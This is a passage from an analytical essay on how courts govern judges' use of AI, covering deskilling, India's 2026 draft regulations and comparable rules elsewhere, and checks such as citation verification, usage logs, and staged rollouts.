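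Critics reply that machines would not serve everyone equally. The News Arena India article warns of two-tier justice, in which some people get a judge and others, whose cases somebody has labelled simple, get a machine. A dispute over a benefit payment may be a simple calculation for the court but decide whether the claimant can pay her rent. Estonia's semi-automated system, which clerks oversee, handles only money claims of up to €7,000. That sum is small for a company but may be several months' wages for a cleaner. Letting claimants decide whether their cases are simple would answer much of this criticism.

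*Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* takes seriously the concern that human judges are biased and opaque, but argues that AI could damage people's sense that a procedure is fair. The experiments support this argument for machines that decide alone, but not for machines with a human reviewer, which courts are most likely to adopt.

### Do judges lose their skill?

Kyrou and French both believe that judges keep their skill by using it, and that AI takes over some of this practice, so judges who rely on it will get worse and may become unable to check its work. Kyrou, who does not knowingly use AI, is most concerned about young lawyers and new judges, who may come to depend on it before their skills have matured. Malaysia's Chief Justice also warns that over-reliance on AI could undermine critical thinking.

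The argument that relying on AI could erode judges' ability to decide is plausible, but none of the judges who make it cites a measurement, and courts do not seem to have looked for one. Kyrou says that AI has not yet had much effect on how Australian judges work, so there may be little loss to measure in Australia. Judges have also long relied on clerks without obviously losing the ability to decide. But a clerk's draft may take days and comes from someone the judge can question, while an LLM can supply a draft for every case.

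The risk of losing skill probably depends on which task the judge gives up. Formatting references teaches her very little, but when she writes her reasons and cannot explain why one witness is more credible than another, she may realise that she has not really decided. Datta, who does the core analysis himself, says the best product is what a judge writes by hand. The Supreme Court of Victoria is testing AI that helps judges navigate the material they are reading, instead of summaries that replace the reading. This seems less likely to weaken their skills.

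A court could check whether using AI makes judges worse at catching mistakes by asking them to decide a few closed cases without it every year. It could plant a mistake in each file, such as a misquoted statute, and compare how often heavy and light users of AI find it. Judges choose how much they use AI, so weaker judges may rely on it more. The court should therefore test them before they get the tool and look for changes over time. If new judges who start with AI find fewer of the planted mistakes each year, the court will know that their approval of AI output is becoming a weaker safeguard, even if the AI is improving.

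## What limits do courts set, and can they be enforced?

Most courts' rules on AI allow software to help with clerical work and research, but require a person to check its output and a judge to decide the case. They differ on risk scores, drafting and disclosure. Many are hard to enforce because they depend on the person using the AI to report a breach. Limits work better when someone else can check compliance, as with a rule that every cited case must exist.

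The table compares six sets of rules, two of which come from court rulings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to see risk scores at sentencing. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT.

| Rules | Allowed | Forbidden | Checks | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's draft regulations (2026, not in force) | Scheduling, transcription, translation, research and summaries, with approval | Risk scores; decisions by AI alone | Reasonable care, unless an officer records reasons for skipping the check | By courts and by parties |
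| Kerala High Court policy (2025) | Approved tools | Using AI to reach findings or judgments | A person verifies all output | Courts keep a record of each use |
| England and Wales guidance (October 2025) | Summaries and administrative work | Private information in public chatbots | The judge checks everything | No general duty on judges |
| EU AI Act (court duties from December 2027) | AI that supports a judge | Predicting crime from profiling alone | Trained people oversee high-risk systems | Courts tell people when a high-risk system helps decide their case |
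| *State v. Loomis* | Risk scores as one factor | Letting a score decide on prison or the length of a sentence | The judge gives independent reasons | Written warnings accompany the score |
| Colombia's T-323 | AI as support | Replacing the judge's reasoning | The judge verifies the output | The judge states how AI was used |

The English guidance leaves a lot to the judge's good sense, discouraging the use of AI for legal analysis but not banning it. Australia is stricter. A guide from March 2026 bars generative AI from judicial decisions, and guidelines for judges of the New South Wales Supreme Court, in force since February 2025, prohibit using it to write reasons, analyse evidence or proofread draft judgments. An English family judge who has AI suggest changes to anonymise a draft judgment would probably break the New South Wales rules if they applied to her, although this is one of the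 safer uses because she knows the text so well.

Elsewhere, few rules bind judges. The Council of Europe's December 2025 guidelines on generative AI in courts are advisory. The US federal courts have interim guidance from July 2025, which warns against delegating decisions to AI. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence has stalled, and it would govern what parties submit to a court rather than how judges use AI.

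### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* would cover every court and tribunal in the country, but they are still a draft. A committee headed by Justice P. S. Narasimha prepared them, according to the Supreme Court Observer. He was one of the two judges who ruled in July that a decision based on fake precedents is no decision at all.

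The committee published the draft on 3 June and gave the public until 20 June to comment. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline to 15 July. On 24 November, an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the regulations as a draft.

If the draft is adopted, the Chief Justice of India would choose when its provisions take effect in the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each of the 25 High Courts would choose for that High Court and the courts below it. The draft sets no deadline and lets provisions start on different dates, so a High Court could bring in the list of permitted uses this year and the duty to audit those uses much later.

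Until then, High Courts set their own policies, and these vary. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* contrasts Kerala, which issued a formal policy and ordered its trial courts to use Adalat AI for testimony, with Gujarat, whose policy expresses considerable reservations and stresses the danger of over-reliance. But Kerala also bars judges from using AI to reach any finding or order and tells courts to record every use.

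Regulation 19 of the national draft would let courts use AI for listing cases, finding defects in filings, transcribing hearings, translating documents, legal research, summaries, anonymising judgments and answering litigants' questions about procedure. Each use would need written approval. A new "Apex Body" of judges, officials and experts would approve uses in the Supreme Court, and an AI committee of judges at the High Court would approve them in the other courts.

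The only drafting on the list is of standard documents such as notices and summonses, not judgments. But the list is "illustrative and not exhaustive", and the same bodies can approve other uses if they give written reasons. A High Court committee could therefore approve a tool that drafts judgments, as long as a judge reviews them.

The draft also favours adoption. Under Regulation 16, every court must look for opportunities to use AI, and anyone who restricts a tool or refuses to permit it must record reasons. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, object that this puts the burden on those who want to be cautious, before anyone has shown that AI improves outcomes. They also read it as requiring court officers to use AI unless they can justify not using it. That probably goes too far, since the regulation concerns refusing permission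 and Regulation 40 lets the supervising officer reject any output. But their first objection is a good one, because a committee that has to justify every refusal, and faces no similar presumption against approval, will tend to approve.

### Which prohibitions are really absolute?

Regulation 20 lists nine prohibitions that no authority may relax, but several contain exceptions. Nobody may train an AI system on personal data "without the prior approval" of the body in charge, which amounts to a licensing rule. Surveillance of judges, lawyers and litigants is forbidden unless another law authorises it. AI output can't serve as independent evidence unless the party submitting it discloses where it came from.

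The ban on risk scores is the clearest limit. A court could not use AI to assess whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, whether he should get bail, or whether a witness is credible. The ban would be easy to apply because it only requires checking whether a bail file contains a score. But it would also prevent Indian courts from finding out whether a well-designed score with a sensible threshold could reduce the number of people jailed while awaiting trial.

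Even this ban may not cover the simplest tools. The draft defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" results from data. A clerk who adds up a defendant's points on paper, using a fixed formula like the PSA's, is arguably not using AI.

A related prohibition may be too broad. It bars the use of AI to predict the future behaviour of parties, witnesses or lawyers in any court process. A court would break this rule by using AI to choose which defendants are likely to forget their hearing and need extra text-message reminders, though a reminder harms nobody. Scheduling software might also break it if it avoids booking a full day for a trial because the lawyer usually asks for a postponement.

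The prohibition on "opaque, or unexplainable" AI that may affect someone's rights is harder to apply. Under the draft, a system is explainable if it can give a person without technical knowledge an understandable account of how it reached an output. An LLM can always produce such an account, but the account may not describe what led to the output. The ban would exclude almost nothing if courts accepted any fluent explanation, but requiring a true one could exclude LLMs from the legal research and summarising that Regulation 19 allows. Regulation 7 makes the ban's meaning even less clear because it calls only for restrictions on opaque systems and closer scrutiny of them.

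The draft's prohibitions are least strict where they bear most directly on adjudication. No court may reach a judgment "alone or solely" through AI, and AI may not decide a case or a sentence without a human in the loop. Judges must evaluate any AI advice independently, but the draft includes no test for whether they have done so.

### What does a ban on "sole" reliance allow?

Almost no court will break a rule against relying "solely" on AI, because somebody has to sign the ruling anyway. A judge who receives a ten-page draft from an LLM, reads the first page, corrects a date and signs has complied with the rule, even though the LLM produced nearly all the reasoning.

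*Loomis* shows that such a limit can require very little. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report rated him a high risk on COMPAS, the commercial risk-assessment tool, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

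Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required every score to come with a written warning that, among other things, the formula is secret and studies suggest the tool may rate minority defendants as riskier than they are.

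The trial judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. This may be true, but nobody can check. Suppose another judge would have given three years but gives six after seeing a high score. She explains that the crime was serious and the defendant has a long record. Both reasons are real and would support three years just as well as six, so her sentence passes the test even though the score doubled it.

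The warning has a similar weakness, since a judge can learn from it that the tool may be wrong but not whether the tool is wrong about the person in front of her.

In reviewing a judge's use of ChatGPT, Colombia's Constitutional Court looked at when he had used it. The judge, in Cartagena, had to decide whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from paying part of the cost of the child's treatment. In January 2023 he ruled for the child, put several questions to ChatGPT, and included the questions and answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It also required judges to be open about their use of AI, verify what it produces, and keep it from replacing their own reasoning.

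However, the order of the paragraphs in a judgment does not prove that the judge reasoned in that order. He could have asked ChatGPT first and written the legal analysis afterwards. The court could examine his use of AI only because he had been candid about it. A judge who had copied the same answers without mentioning them would probably never have had to explain himself.

### Does disclosure work?

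India's draft would require a court to tell the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" in a way that may affect their case. Lawyers and litigants would have to file a declaration whenever they use AI to prepare a document, however small its contribution.

The draft's AI declaration could become almost meaningless. The draft exempts ordinary software unless it has AI built in, but word processors increasingly do. If lawyers have to declare an AI grammar check in the same way as an argument written entirely by a chatbot, most documents will soon carry the declaration and judges will stop noticing it. TaxGuru reports that the Chartered Accountants Association of Surat has asked for a materiality threshold for these declarations.

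The association of lawyers entitled to file at the Supreme Court wants to abolish the duty to disclose AI use. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* reports that the association thinks routine disclosure would be impractical, could prejudice clients and might influence the judge. The association notes that lawyers are already responsible for the accuracy of what they file, and proposes that they instead certify that they have personally verified every case and statute they cite.

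The association has an obvious interest in avoiding scrutiny, but its alternative, the certificate, is easier to verify. Nobody can easily tell whether a lawyer's declaration about AI is true, whereas anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. The certificate also covers false citations from other sources, such as one copied from an old textbook. It would not reveal that a chatbot had written a misleading summary of the evidence, so there is still some reason to require disclosure when AI has supplied facts or arguments.

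Software that detects AI writing can't make up for dishonest declarations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 filings contain undeclared AI text. A detector that finds 80 of them but also flags 5 percent of the other 900 would flag 125 filings, 45 of them wrongly, so a court could not fairly punish a lawyer on that evidence.

Another filing duty, which could be more burdensome, is hidden in one of the draft's definitions. No one may file content from generative AI unless a central mechanism has verified it, and Regulation 44 sets up a new authority to oversee this. India's Supreme Court received about 75,000 filings in 2025. If half contained some AI text and each check took 20 minutes, the work would occupy about seven people full time. That is manageable, but the Supreme Court receives only a tiny share of India's cases. If the authority also had to check trial court filings, the checks could easily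 create a new backlog.

Few judges face a comparable duty. In England and Wales, the guidance does not generally require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so Judge McNall's disclosure in the tax case was voluntary. South Africa has drafted a disclosure duty, which might have helped in the Johannesburg school case, where the parties could not prove how the acting judge had prepared his ruling. But a judge who has broken the rules by copying from a chatbot has a strong reason not to disclose it, so disclosure mainly provides information about judges who use AI carefully.

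### Who has to check the output?

India's draft regulations require "reasonable care" to verify AI output before anyone uses it, but the officer responsible for the tool may skip verification if he records his reasons in writing. The draft doesn't specify which reasons are good enough, so a heavy workload could presumably qualify. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the regulations to list limited grounds for skipping verification, which seems the minimum. It would be simpler to delete the exception for anything that a judge will rely on.

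The exception would not protect the resulting judgment either. In its July ruling, the Supreme Court of India said courts must set a decision aside if even "an iota" of fake material enters it. A judge could therefore follow the regulations, record a reason for not checking a list of precedents, and still produce a void judgment. The same ruling describes how hard it would be for courts to verify every case that lawyers cite. The strict rule is compatible with that difficulty only if software does the routine checking.

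Administrative tools would get a broader exemption. If the AI secretariat, the office that supports each committee, certifies such a tool as reliable, nobody would have to verify each output before using it. This is sensible for software that formats a summons. But the draft also classes scheduling as administrative, and scheduling software determines whose trial comes first. Courts should be able to exempt the summons software without exempting the scheduling software.

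European law focuses on whether people can oversee the tool. The AI Act's high-risk category covers tools that help judges with facts or law, but not tools for ancillary work. Article 6 also exempts systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or only prepare for an assessment, provided they don't materially influence the decision. The supplier decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It might well describe a tool that summarises case files as preparatory, even though omissions from the summary can change who wins.

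Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Courts must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

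Even then, they will not guarantee that a judge has time to use the "overrule" button. Vos's judge with 1,000 recommendations to review could have perfect training, full authority and a well-designed screen, and still have only two minutes for each case. A court could set a daily limit on AI drafts. If a proper review takes 30 minutes and a judge has five hours a day for it, she should receive no more than ten. The court would then also have to be honest about how much time the tool saves.

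Enforcing the European rules against courts will also be delicate. Each EU country decides how far to fine its own public bodies, and the Act bars regulators from interfering with judges' judicial work. That protects judges from government pressure, but it also makes a judge's use of the software harder for regulators to inspect than the software itself.

### Courts auditing themselves

India's draft requires a technical and ethical assessment before approval and an audit at least once a year afterwards. Each court must keep a register of its AI systems, their audits and any incidents, and each High Court must publish an annual report. This would be an improvement, because nobody has assessed the effects of the tools already in use.

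The audits must be in-house, however, and courts may not share source code or data with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. The committee that approves a tool also oversees the office that audits it, and courts are also expected to look for uses for AI. If an audit found that a tool had been garbling testimony for a year, the committee would have to admit that it approved the tool. SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026) calls for independent oversight, and the Surat accountants want independent but confidential audits.

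Independent researchers can test an AI tool even if its code is secret. A university could give a transcription tool 200 hours of recorded Malayalam speech and count the errors that change the meaning. The court could then publish the error count while keeping the code private. Outsiders would know whether the transcripts were accurate, though they would still have to trust the court about how the vendor handles its data.

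A yearly audit can also miss changes to the software. SFLC.in points out that the draft has no specific provisions for reviewing updates. If an auditor approves a tool in January and the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, the court could use an untested model for ten months. Repeating a short standard test after every update would fix this with little extra work.

The lawyers' association wants tools such as SUPACE and SUVAS audited before the new system starts. The draft would let these tools stay in use for up to a year after the start while the secretariat reviews them. The association also wants a phased rollout, with no AI in work that directly affects people's rights until safeguards exist. It criticises the draft's overlapping committees as too bureaucratic, but also asks for seats on several of them.

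The draft is weakest on what happens after a breach. Someone harmed by a prohibited use can apply to the court where it happened, which may mean complaining to the judge who used the AI. Someone harmed because an officer didn't verify a transcript can't apply under the draft, although other legal remedies remain open. A committee that learns of a prohibited use can suspend the tool, but this achieves little if a judge pasted the file into a public chatbot on his phone. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R note that the draft doesn't cover how courts would monitor tools outside the approved list.

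Much of the risk probably comes from unapproved tools, whose use a register of approved systems will not show. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44 percent of the judges and other respondents had used tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9 percent had received any training or information about AI.

### Checks that could work

#### Looking up every citation

Checking citations is the easiest limit to enforce, because it works whichever tool produced the text and whether or not anyone admits using one. Indian registries currently have no tool, procedure or duty to confirm that a cited case exists, according to Law and Other Things. A court could use a program to check cases and quotations against their sources in every filing, and in every judgment before the judge signs it.

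The program cannot judge whether a real case supports the argument, so a person should check this in a random sample of judgments. Suppose a court audits one judgment in ten. A judge who misuses precedents once has a 10 percent chance of being found out. If she does it in 20 judgments, the chance that the audit picks at least one of them is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). An audit of this size would miss many individual mistakes but catch most judges who misuse precedents this often.

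Courts also need to decide what happens when a check finds a problem. The Supreme Court of India told the Bar Council, which regulates lawyers, to set up a committee and specify the disciplinary action for citing fake cases. The court called a judge's reliance on such cases "a serious lapse" but gave no similar instruction about judges.

#### Keeping a log

An approved AI system can automatically record what a judge asked, the output it gave, when she opened it and how much of it appears in the judgment. Kerala's policy already requires courts to record each use and how a person verified the result, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Under the Act, users must keep those logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for courts because an appeal may take years, so the logs should be kept until no further appeal is possible.

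Judges have good reasons to keep their half-formed thoughts private. A court could seal the log and let a senior judge from another court open it only when there is specific evidence of a problem, such as a citation to an invented case. It could also publish totals that reveal nothing about any one judgment. If a judge approved 400 drafts in a month without changing a word, and had each file open for an average of 90 seconds, the court could tell from those figures that the human review had failed, without reading her prompts.

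A log will not record a judge's use of a chatbot on a personal phone. Giving judges a good approved tool reduces the temptation to use an unapproved one, provided the logging does not deter them from using the approved tool.

#### Deciding before looking

A judge could also write down a provisional result and her main reasons before seeing the software's recommendation or draft. A court could then verify that she had decided first, which is the point that saved the Colombian judge. The record would also show how much the tool influences decisions. If a judge changes her provisional result in 30 of 200 cases after seeing the AI's answer, a colleague can check whether those 30 changes were improvements.

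The rule takes some discipline to follow. A judge in a hurry could type "claim allowed" every time and wait for the AI's answer, though a log full of identical entries would make this obvious. And if she has read only an AI summary of the file, her provisional view is already partly shaped by AI. The rule therefore works best when she reads the main documents herself, which makes it too slow for trivial matters but reasonable for a contested custody case or a prison sentence.

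#### Testing the tool before everyone has it

India's draft allows courts to test a tool's accuracy, fairness and reliability in a closed environment before they adopt it. The draft should make this test compulsory for any tool that affects evidence or decisions. But the test can't show how a tool affects real cases, because the draft rightly forbids courts from using the test results in actual decisions. For example, a summariser might score well in the test and still lead busy judges to stop reading the files.

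A court could find that out with a staged rollout. If it can equip only 50 of 100 courtrooms in the first year, it can choose them by lottery and compare the two groups when the year ends. It would need to count the cases each judge resolves, which nobody did in Pakistan. It would also need reviewers to check a sample of files for errors without knowing which judges had the tool. The court should decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the tool. Even a bad result may not be enough to get the tool removed once every courtroom has it and the staff have forgotten how they worked without it.
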